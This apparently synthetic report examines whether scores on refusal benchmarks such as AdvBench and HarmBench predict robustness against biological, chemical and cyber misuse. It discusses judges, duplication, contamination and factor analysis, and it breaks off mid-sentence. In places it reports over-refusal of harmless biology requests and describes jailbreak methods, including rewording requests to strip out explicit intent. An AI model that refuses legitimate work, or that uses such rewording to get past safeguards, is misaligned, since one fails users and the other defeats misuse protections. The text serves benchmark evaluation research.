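# Whether refusing a fixed list of harmful requests predicts robustness on unlisted catastrophic capabilities

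## What a refusal score is taken to show

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how often an AI model declines and how often it complies. AdvBench and HarmBench are well-known examples. Each item, known as a behavior, is one harmful request or task, such as writing a phishing email or building a weapon. Developers report scores on these benchmarks when they release a model, and readers often take the scores as evidence about dangers that the benchmarks barely cover.

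Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that the need to prevent large-scale harm, such as engineered pathogens or attacks through undiscovered software flaws, drives safety testing, and that testers typically check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The main catastrophic domains, meaning fields in which misuse could cause mass casualties or very large damage, are biological, chemical, nuclear and serious cyber misuse. How much a good score on a general list of harmful requests shows about those domains depends on what the score is meant to predict.

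### From a list of requests to a number

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it to decline requests that break the developer's rules, a step called refusal training. Many developers also run classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for a defined kind of harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses small classifiers to detect requests to its Fable 5 model for risky biology tasks, and passes blocked requests to a less capable model. A safeguard is anything that prevents misuse, including refusal training and classifiers.

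A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks work on a single request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so it is far more useful to an attacker, who has to find it only once.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with all the usual parts. It uses 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards ranging from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. Eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) received every request, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreaks. A group of language models, calibrated against human labels, judged whether each response broke a written standard. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones. The benchmark distinguishes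 the hazard, which is the kind of harm at stake, from the attack, which is the means of getting the model to help with it. A model can do well on plain requests and still respond unsafely when someone uses a jailbreak.

The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with or without a stated jailbreak. A model that refuses 98% of plain requests has an attack success rate of 2%, though the name is a little misleading when there is no attack.

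A refusal score depends heavily on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one attack with 50 requests on each of three models, for 150 cases. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%). A language model that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted four (2.7%). The team read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only repeated the request in English. More careful judges also disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six popular ones, which use different definitions of success.

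Small judging errors matter most when true failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the harmless responses. The reported rate will be about 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or 4.7%, and most of that will be harmless responses flagged by mistake. These numbers are invented, but the formula comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges did tend to mark safe responses as unsafe.

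### A notation for the score

Write r(m, D, A) for the attack success rate of model m on a set of requests D under attack A:

r(m, D, A) = (number of requests in D that m answers under A) ÷ (number of requests in D)

When nobody uses a jailbreak, A is "none". The judge and the number of tries per request do not appear in the formula, so any comparison between two values of r has to hold both fixed.

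The letter m stands for a whole system, not only the trained model inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on the consumer website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions. The same trained model therefore failed about eleven times as often through the programming interface (5.33% compared with 0.47%). Systems also change after release. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio (2026) reran a biology refusal benchmark over about a month, and the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

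D is a sample from a larger set of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Researchers run a trial to estimate what would happen to a wider group of patients, and the estimate is only as good as the match between that group and the patients enrolled. Similarly, a list of requests is useful to the extent that it resembles the requests one cares about. Even a single benchmark can include prompts that don't resemble them. In one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

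### The inference, with an example

Suppose a benchmark L contains 300 requests about fraud, harassment, drugs, hacking, weapons and other topics. Six of them concern biology. A model refuses 294 of the 300, or 98%, so r(m, L, none) = 0.02. Someone concludes from this score that the model is safe against biological misuse.

There is some reason to infer robustness on unlisted harms from a refusal score. A model that refuses requests for bombs, forged prescriptions and stolen passwords may well have learned something general about harm, and at least some of that would probably carry over to pathogens. The way people publish scores also encourages this inference. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five evaluations into one number, intended to help users and decision-makers choose models. The index includes self-harm, child safety, weapons and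 offensive hacking, and a reader who sees only the overall score cannot tell which of them a model handles badly.

Anthropic does not treat a general refusal score as enough to show that its own model is robust on catastrophic capabilities. In the document that reports the 94.67% and 99.53% figures, it assesses biological and chemical risk in a separate chapter, against separate thresholds. One threshold is whether the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. Anthropic judges that this model could, and it relies on dedicated biology safeguards for the version on general release.

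### Ranking, level and worst case

Let U be a set of requests that a benchmark does not list. In the running example, U is the many requests for help with biological misuse that are not among the benchmark's 300 items. Someone who says "It scored 98%, so it is safe" could be relying on quite different claims about U.

The ranking claim is that models that do better on the list usually do better on unlisted harms too. In symbols, if r(m₁, L, A) is lower than r(m₂, L, A), then r(m₁, U, A) is usually lower than r(m₂, U, A). The claim is about a group of models and doesn't give a failure rate for any of them.

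The level claim is that the failure rate on unlisted harms is close to the rate on listed harms: r(m, U, A) ≈ r(m, L, A). Anyone who applies the 2% figure from the general list to biology is making this claim, usually without noticing.

The worst-case claim is that no attack below a stated budget succeeds on unlisted harms, so r(m, U, A) = 0 for every such attack A. Without that limit, the claim is almost certainly false of every existing model. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

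The ranking claim can be true while the other two are badly wrong. The numbers below are invented attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | General list, no jailbreak | Unlisted biological requests, no jailbreak | Unlisted biological requests, best attack under $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2% | 15% | 70% |
| X | 4% | 22% | 78% |
| Y | 9% | 40% | 85% |
| Z | 20% | 65% | 96% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so the ranking claim holds. A company choosing between W and Z by the general list would choose correctly. But model W, which scored 98%, answers 15% of the biological requests, more than seven times the rate expected under the level claim. The worst-case claim fails for all four models, because an attacker with a modest budget can get past the safeguards most of the time.

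The level claim can also be wrong in the other direction. If a developer runs a strong classifier for biology and nothing comparable for fraud, its model might fail on biological requests much less often than on harmful requests in general. A score of 98% is compatible with either case, so it is unreliable as an estimate of the biological failure rate.

Each claim also needs different evidence. The ranking claim needs scores for many models on both the listed and the unlisted requests. The level claim needs a fair sample of the unlisted requests. The worst-case claim needs capable people to try to break the system, and if they fail, that shows only that those people did not break it with the time and money they had. The safety research organization FAR.AI ran a test of this last kind in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend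 to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four leading models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

### Why catastrophic domains strain the inference

Most general lists contain few requests from catastrophic domains. Maple and colleagues give indiscriminate weapons 24 of their 264 requests, the same number as defamation. In the running example, six of the 300 requests come from catastrophic domains, and the model answered six requests. If those are the same six, the model refused everything except the biology requests and still scored 98%. The score alone doesn't show whether this happened. Anyone with the item-level results could check quickly, although six requests would still be very little evidence.

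Expertise is a further difficulty. A general list tends to contain requests that any author could write and any judge could grade, and these are often requests that an attacker would not need the model for. What matters for misuse is uplift, meaning how much a model increases what a person could do without it. Brown and colleagues define it for a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

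where the first term is the share of tasks that an attacker completes accurately using the strong, guarded model and the second is the share that a weak model with no safeguards completes. If the weak model can already do nearly everything on the list, Δ is close to zero whatever the strong model does. That is roughly the situation they found, with internet searches and weak models sufficient for most existing safety tasks.

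A refusal rate measures a model's willingness to answer, not the quality of its answers. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) audited 32 models on biosecurity requests. Most of the models refused almost nothing, yet the share of responses predicted to be functionally harmful ranged from 0% to 50.7%, largely in line with how capable the models were at biology. On unmodified prompts, near-complete refusal kept predicted harm low, but partial refusal did not.

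Even "biological misuse" covers requests with different levels of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides the path to a weapon into stages and finds that uplift is large for information but low and uncertain for the whole chain, where physical work and hands-on skill still limit people. Answering a textbook question about a pathogen and helping troubleshoot a failed experiment would each add one failure to r, although they are not equally worrying.

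Many of the requests that matter are also dual-use, meaning the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem for now by restricting its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. This is a sensible way to start an index, but it leaves out the dual-use requests that a careful attacker would make. When a benchmark does include them, it is hard to define a correct score. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests dual-use cyber tasks, sets no single correct threshold for refusal, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) argues that no benchmark of its kind can prescribe one. The latter also found significant refusal rates on routine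 biology tasks, with refusals depending more on the surface wording of a request than on the underlying science. With Fable 5, Anthropic knowingly blocked a good deal of legitimate biology because the misuse it feared could be catastrophic.

Finally, one success can matter. For most listed harms an average is a reasonable summary, because a model that writes half as many harassing messages does roughly half the damage. But if one person gets a usable pathogen recipe, thousands of earlier refusals do not reduce the harm, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports domain-specific rates as the chance of a break within one attempt. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on biological misuse. How quickly such chances add up depends on how similar the attempts are. Nguyen and colleagues calculate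 that if attempts are independent, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never succeed however often someone repeats them, so the 60% figure is only illustrative.

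## What the common benchmarks contain

A refusal score is an estimate from a sample of requests, so it depends on who wrote the sample and what they left out. Five lists appear often in research on refusals and jailbreaks: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. All five date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field, but they remain in use. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on refusal training, still reports results on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), an audit of AdvBench and HarmBench, Golchin and Wetter counted over 5,700 papers citing those two lists and their main derivatives.

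### How researchers made the lists

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AdvBench to test the automated jailbreak method they describe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wrote 50 harmful requests themselves, then showed five at a time to an "uncensored" language model, meaning one without refusal training, and had it write ten more in each round. The public list has 520 uncategorized behaviors, with themes including threats, discrimination, misinformation, cybercrime and dangerous advice. Its automatic judge searches each response for stock refusal phrases.

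Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote *HarmBench* mostly by hand. They had GPT-4 summarize the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary to guide them in writing requests for things that would break laws or widely held norms. HarmBench has 510 requests, 110 of which come with an image. Of the other 400, 200 are short and self-contained, 100 come with a passage of context, and 100 are to reproduce copyrighted books or song lyrics. The team trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to grade responses to everything except the copyright requests. A clear attempt counts as a success even if, for example, the malware doesn't run, because the team wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability.

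StrongREJECT takes the opposite view of failed attempts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that researchers had been exaggerating how well jailbreaks work by counting any response that wasn't a refusal. Their scoring rule is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and a language model rates the other two terms between 0 and 1. A response that agrees to help but contains nothing usable scores zero, the same as a refusal. One that is fully specific but only half convincing scores 0.75. The list has 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. About 70% of the prompts are new, and roughly 10% come from AdvBench.

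JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the smallest of the five, contains 100 behaviors, ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. It pairs each behavior with a harmless request on the same topic to check for over-refusal. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for searching for refusal phrases. HarmBench's judge had matched human labels on 93.2% of its own validation data but matched the experts on only 78.3% of responses here, largely because it flagged harmless ones. A judge's accuracy on one list therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

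*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Its authors chose equal numbers to fix an imbalance in ten earlier datasets, which had about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. A small Mistral model trained on human labels judges the responses. The benchmark also includes 8,800 prompts made by rewording every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and translations. Many developers allow some of the 44 topics. For example, most models tested gave legal advice, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it. A low refusal rate on SORRY-Bench may therefore reflect a developer's policy more than a weak safeguard.

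These lists share material. Of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. SORRY-Bench takes its topics partly from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, although only 26 of its 440 requests are identical to earlier ones. A model's doing well on all five is therefore weaker evidence than its doing well on five separately written lists.

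### Requests from catastrophic domains

Few of the requests on these lists concern catastrophic domains. The table gives the closest categories in each list. The HarmBench entries are from the version in HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that runs the same five safety datasets on many models. HELM sends HarmBench's text requests to each model without a jailbreak, and two language models judge the responses. The item counts come from *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), which audited the suite.

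| Benchmark | Behaviors | Chemical, biological or nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | no categories | no categories |
| HarmBench (HELM version) | 398 | 56, including illegal drugs | 67 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | no category | 10 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | no category | no category |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | one category of 10, shared with drugs, bombs and guns | 20 |

A list can contain relevant requests outside these categories. For example, one of SORRY-Bench's environmental crime requests involves a virus that kills plants or animals. Still, HarmBench clearly has the largest share of relevant requests, with 14% of its HELM items in the chemical and biological category and 17% in cybercrime. Even these figures overstate the relevant share, because the chemical and biological category includes recreational drugs and the cybercrime category includes getting past CAPTCHAs, the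 puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. HarmBench has no nuclear category. A model that complied with all 56 chemical and biological requests and refused everything else would score 86%.

The requests also cover a narrow range, partly because benchmark designers chose ones that are easy to score. Mazeika and colleagues made several passes through HarmBench to remove or change requests that someone might plausibly make for a good reason. Their example is inserting custom DNA into a virus, which many students and researchers have reason to ask about. This makes the correct response uncontroversial, but it leaves HarmBench, like Artificial Analysis' index, with few dual-use requests. The team also cut details that could help an attacker, which is sensible for a public dataset but makes the remaining requests less realistic.

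For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. The responses are therefore easy to check and can be published without revealing anything dangerous, but the prompts can provide little evidence about uplift.

A small test by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that AdvBench has the same problem. One of them took 20 behaviors from each of several lists and spent ten minutes searching Google for answers. The search answered half of the AdvBench behaviors and none of HarmBench's contextual requests. This fits what Brown and colleagues found for most existing safety tasks. HarmBench's contextual requests are probably the most informative items on any of the five lists. The HELM version has 99 of them, covering six kinds of harm.

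Many of the cyber items are vague too. AdvBench includes requests to break into a corporate network or exploit flaws in an operating system, without naming either one. A model can respond to these with a page of generalities, and a lenient judge will count that as a failure to refuse. Someone attempting serious misuse would more likely have a particular target and a long series of technical questions, and a single exchange tests very little of that.

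### Repetition and wording

The lists contain near-duplicates, so they test fewer different things than they have items. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench, nearly 5% of the list. Current work still has this repetition. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 prompts, including items from AdvBench, and at least three of them are requests for a homemade explosive in slightly different words.

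Golchin and Wetter measured duplication more systematically by comparing every pair of items within a dataset. They counted an item as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other item reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench items were nearly identical to another item, and at 0.99, over 11% were close to exact copies. No single threshold is obviously right, so they ran the same comparison on a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, 16% at the same threshold, but a GSM8K sample of HarmBench's size had only 3.5%.

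Fewer than 60 of AdvBench's 520 requests have no close neighbor on the list by the 0.85 standard. If a model has learned to refuse one request for a bomb tutorial, its refusal of the other 23 provides little further information. Duplicates also give some harms extra weight in the average only because the model that wrote the list generated requests about them repeatedly.

In their audit, Golchin and Wetter also found that many of the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined make bad intent explicit, such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that even minimally capable attackers rarely write like this, because the wording is likely to trigger a refusal. When they removed such language but kept the harmful intent, models that had refused nearly all of the original requests answered most of the reworded ones.

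This result makes it hard to read a high score on either list as evidence that a model recognizes harm in general, since some of the score seems to come from recognizing suspicious words. The claim about attackers is right for careful ones, but plenty of careless people probably do type exactly what they want. Xie and colleagues say that SORRY-Bench mainly tests for these average bad users, and they leave determined adversaries to other tests. Blunt requests can reasonably test whether a model stops careless users, but the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are probably more careful.

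### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item, so its scores no longer distinguish the models. Three of the datasets in HELM Safety are saturated: SimpleSafetyTests, which contains 100 blunt requests; Anthropic Red Team, which reuses prompts from people's attempts to provoke an earlier model; and the harmful half of XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Stewart and colleagues found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on these three datasets across 81 models, even though a response passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

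HarmBench had a mean pass rate of 0.67, so it still separates models to some extent, but a statistical analysis in the same audit suggests that its score mixes several traits. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page marks the dataset as saturated, which is compatible with the audit's result if the label refers to the best models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which uses HELM scores to compare AI companies, lists HarmBench scores of 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.47 for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4.

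Averaging hides much of this difference. HELM's overall score is the mean of a model's scores on five datasets, and the leading companies' models score almost the same on four of them. Grok 4 therefore scored 0.84 overall despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, while GPT-5 scored 0.98 overall.

Models scored near the ceiling on some of these lists from the start, because the lists were built from requests that models already refused. Saturation on them therefore doesn't show that models have learned to refuse a fair sample of harmful requests. StrongREJECT included a prompt only if the latest models from the major providers declined it. AdvBench likewise used content that most models with safety training would not produce when asked directly. In the AdvBench paper's 2023 tests, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the plain requests, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 with none,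 so a refusal rate of 98% on the unmodified list was already ordinary that year. Choosing such requests made sense for testing attacks, since an attack can only be shown to work on a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

### Public prompts in training data

Most of these lists are free to download, but SORRY-Bench requires an access request. The prompts can enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, when a developer collects text from the web, or on purpose, when the developer uses the prompts as examples of what to refuse. A model trained on them does refuse those requests, but its score is then weak evidence of how it handles requests it has not seen.

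Deliberate reuse of benchmark prompts is easy to find. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a set of 2,000 harmful prompts used to train monitors, which are systems that detect harmful requests. Of these prompts, 28% come from four benchmarks: 250 from AdvBench, 135 from HarmBench, 133 from StrongREJECT and 42 from JailbreakBench. The researchers kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split between training and test data. But another team that tested one of these monitors on AdvBench would partly be testing it on its own training data, and might not know it.

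Checking for exact matches between training data and test prompts is useful, but it can't rule out paraphrases. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a new safety-training method, ran this check, which is more than many papers do, and found that one common set of safety data shares topics with the benchmarks but no exact prompts. AdvBench, however, is full of paraphrases. If someone trained a model on a random half of it and tested the model on the other half, many test items would have a near-copy in the training half. HarmBench has a rule against this, which works only if people follow it. Developers of attacks and defenses may use 100 behaviors for tuning, but not the other 410 or anything with the same meaning.

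Published jailbreaks can lose their value as tests in the same way. Chao and colleagues released the attack prompts they collected, partly so that developers could train on them. One attack had succeeded on 47% of JailbreakBench with GPT-3.5. After the release, its success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, and the team thinks safety patches are the likely cause. A patch may stop a published prompt without stopping new ones made by the same method, so the lower figure could overstate how much safer the models became.

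It is unclear how much contamination has inflated the scores of commercial models. Xie and colleagues did not know whether it would become as serious for safety benchmarks as it is for tests of ability, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check. Xie and colleagues propose using a private set of prompts, and MLCommons already does something like this. According to Maple and colleagues, its general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private test set, and its jailbreak benchmark keeps the attacks secret as well.

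### What the lists are good for

Much of this criticism faults the lists for not doing something they were never designed to do. Zou and colleagues used AdvBench to test whether their attack worked, and said explicitly that it was not meant to settle what a model should be allowed to say. HarmBench's main purpose was to make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, which made it impossible to tell which attack was best. Changing only the maximum response length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, and there was no standard length across papers.

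Mazeika and colleagues fixed the requests, response length and judge, which let them run 18 attacks against 33 models under the same conditions. They found that no attack worked on every model, no model resisted every attack, and, contrary to earlier work, larger models within a family were no more robust than smaller ones. These findings don't depend on the list being a fair sample of all harm. If one attack succeeds twice as often as another on the same requests, that is useful to know even if many of the requests are clumsy. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) similarly argues that HarmBench is especially valuable for improving attacks and defenses together under controlled conditions.

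The lists are also quick and inexpensive to run. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all of StrongREJECT in about 15 minutes for less than $1. SORRY-Bench's judge grades a full set of responses in around ten seconds on one graphics processor, compared with more than four minutes for GPT-4o. JailbreakBench uses a judge with public weights, so a company can't change it without warning, and running it through a cloud service moves the results by at most one to three percentage points. A developer can therefore test every version of a model during training and notice quickly if refusals get worse.

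Standard lists also help outsiders, who can challenge a public list with known flaws more easily than a private one. When Stanford CRFM, the research center behind HELM, launched *HELM Safety* in 2024, it cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models. Companies and government institutes often ran their own tests without publishing enough for others to check them.

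Public lists of harmful requests probably can't cover catastrophic domains well, however carefully people write them. To be widely useful, a list has to be safe to publish and easy for non-experts to grade. A detailed request for help with a dangerous pathogen is usually neither, and publishing a good answer to grade against would be more dangerous. Adding more requests like those already listed would improve the estimate for ordinary harms but do little to cover catastrophic domains.

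## Whether safety scores measure one common trait

Researchers can test the ranking claim by correlating many models' scores on a general list with their scores on unlisted harms. A correlation runs from −1 (the best models on one test are the worst on the other) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Many studies use the Spearman correlation, which suits this claim because it compares only the models' rankings.

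When scores on many tests rise and fall together, a simple explanation is that they all depend on one underlying trait. Statisticians call this trait a latent factor because it can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from the scores. Each test has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should be about the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at about 0.72. If the correlations for many pairs of tests are far from these products, one factor is not enough to explain the scores.

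A single factor would support the ranking claim. If one general tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the scores on fraud, harassment and drugs, it would probably affect responses to requests about pathogens too. But a factor describes differences among a particular group of models, so it does not show what leads any one model to refuse a request.

### Item response theory

A refusal rate gives every request the same weight, although some requests reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each model's trait level and each request's difficulty from pass and fail data. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely to a request is

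P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the model's trait level and b is the request's difficulty, which is high if even fairly safe models tend to answer the request. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%.

The table applies the formula to two invented models and three invented requests.

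| Request | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | P(pass), model with θ = 0 | P(pass), model with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 1 | 95% | 98% |
| Harder, sharp | 0.5 | 3 | 18% | 82% |
| Harder, blurry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |

Both models nearly always refuse the easy request, so it does little to distinguish them. The sharp request distinguishes them well. The blurry one is equally difficult, but the models' responses to it depend mostly on something other than θ. In practice, software estimates all values of θ, a and b together from a table of which models passed which requests.

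The method can separate models whose raw scores are nearly the same. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had raw scores above 0.95, but their estimated trait levels ran from 1.19 to 6.06. These distances deserve some caution because a model that scores 0.999 on 1,000 requests has failed only one, so its exact position depends on very few responses. The estimates also put the models in almost the same order as the raw scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

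Item response theory is more useful here for testing whether there is a common trait. The formula gives each model a single trait value, θ. Researchers can fit a version with several traits per model and check whether it better predicts responses held out of the fitting. If it does, a single refusal score combines several traits.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two traits

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight benchmarks and 192 models with one billion to about a trillion parameters. Five of the benchmarks are lists of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark. The others are OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful; Health-ORSC, which concerns health; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

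The team fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance among models across the eight estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The one-factor version also fitted the observed correlations poorly.

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark grouped on one factor, which the team calls refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, although they use different judges and mostly different requests. This is good evidence for a modest version of the ranking claim. HarmBench scores alone could predict the order of these models on SORRY-Bench quite well.

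The other two lists of harmful requests did not group with them. Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, on a factor almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). AdvBench grouped with Health-ORSC, on a factor the team calls contextual harm, which correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65. So using AdvBench as the general list would give a somewhat different ranking from using HarmBench, even though both supposedly test the same thing.

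AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by searching for fixed phrases. Some of what the two share may therefore come from the scoring and have little to do with harm, so AdvBench may not measure a distinct kind of safety. The researchers say that their factor names only summarize which tests grouped together, and they treat "at least two" factors as the reliable result. In a separate analysis of individual responses, adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. A third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little.

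### Refusal and over-refusal

OR-Bench-Hard also loaded on the refusal strictness factor, but with the opposite sign. Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. *PowerBench* (2026) makes the same point, drawing on earlier over-refusal benchmarks, and treats a model's overall refusal rate as a trait of the model.

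Models show a similar trade-off on expert-written biology requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the requests it should refuse, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests that the strictest models refused were mainly on topics close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety, rather than on biology in general.

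A high refusal score can therefore mean that a model recognizes harm well, that it is cautious about anything suspicious, or both. General caution supports the ranking claim, because a cautious model will probably refuse many unlisted harmful requests whether or not it understands why they are dangerous. But it will also refuse many legitimate requests, and a developer under pressure to fix that may reduce the caution that produced the good score.

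Models tend to show this trade-off, but not all do. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous requests, up from 45.5%, with little change on the harmless ones. Over the same period, refusals by the company's programming interface, rather than the model itself, went from none to nearly 100%. It seems a targeted filter can raise refusals in one domain without making the model more cautious elsewhere. That is good for users, but it also means the model's biology score can change while its score on a general list stays the same.

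Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that trait estimates from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had an average correlation of −0.18 when higher meant better on all three. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that higher meant stricter on all three, the average was 0.78. Averaging the three scores without this reversal would partly cancel out strictness, the one thing they have in common. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to reward balance, but the result would no longer measure strictness.

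### Weak agreement between benchmarks

A broader comparison is less encouraging. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They labeled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. After removing eight benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably, they calculated how well the remaining rankings agreed.

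Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks mostly correlated with scores on others of the same kind, but correlations between refusal benchmarks varied widely, and many were near zero or negative. In the worst cases, using one refusal benchmark to predict which of two models would score better on another would be no better than chance.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark's scoring format matters more than the concept it measures. They compared refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free responses checked for an exact match, and free responses graded by a language model. Benchmarks tended to correlate more when they shared a concept or a format, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275 compared with 0.138). When they only distinguished language-model grading from the other two formats, the format coefficient rose to 0.526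 and the concept effect disappeared.

This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmarks graded by a language model in this comparison were the free-response refusal benchmarks, so "same format" and "same concept" mean nearly the same thing there. One refusal benchmark was multiple choice, and it ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like the free-response refusal tests did. It correlated at about 0.5 with questions from a law school admission test. Choosing the right option about a harmful request is a different task from declining the request, so some of the low correlations probably come from comparing multiple-choice tests with free-response ones. Others may come from mixing plain requests with jailbreaks. Desai and colleagues say that low agreement does not show that a benchmark is badly made, since refusal may have several parts.

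Agreement is also low among tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four agent-safety benchmarks. Eighteen models completed three of them:
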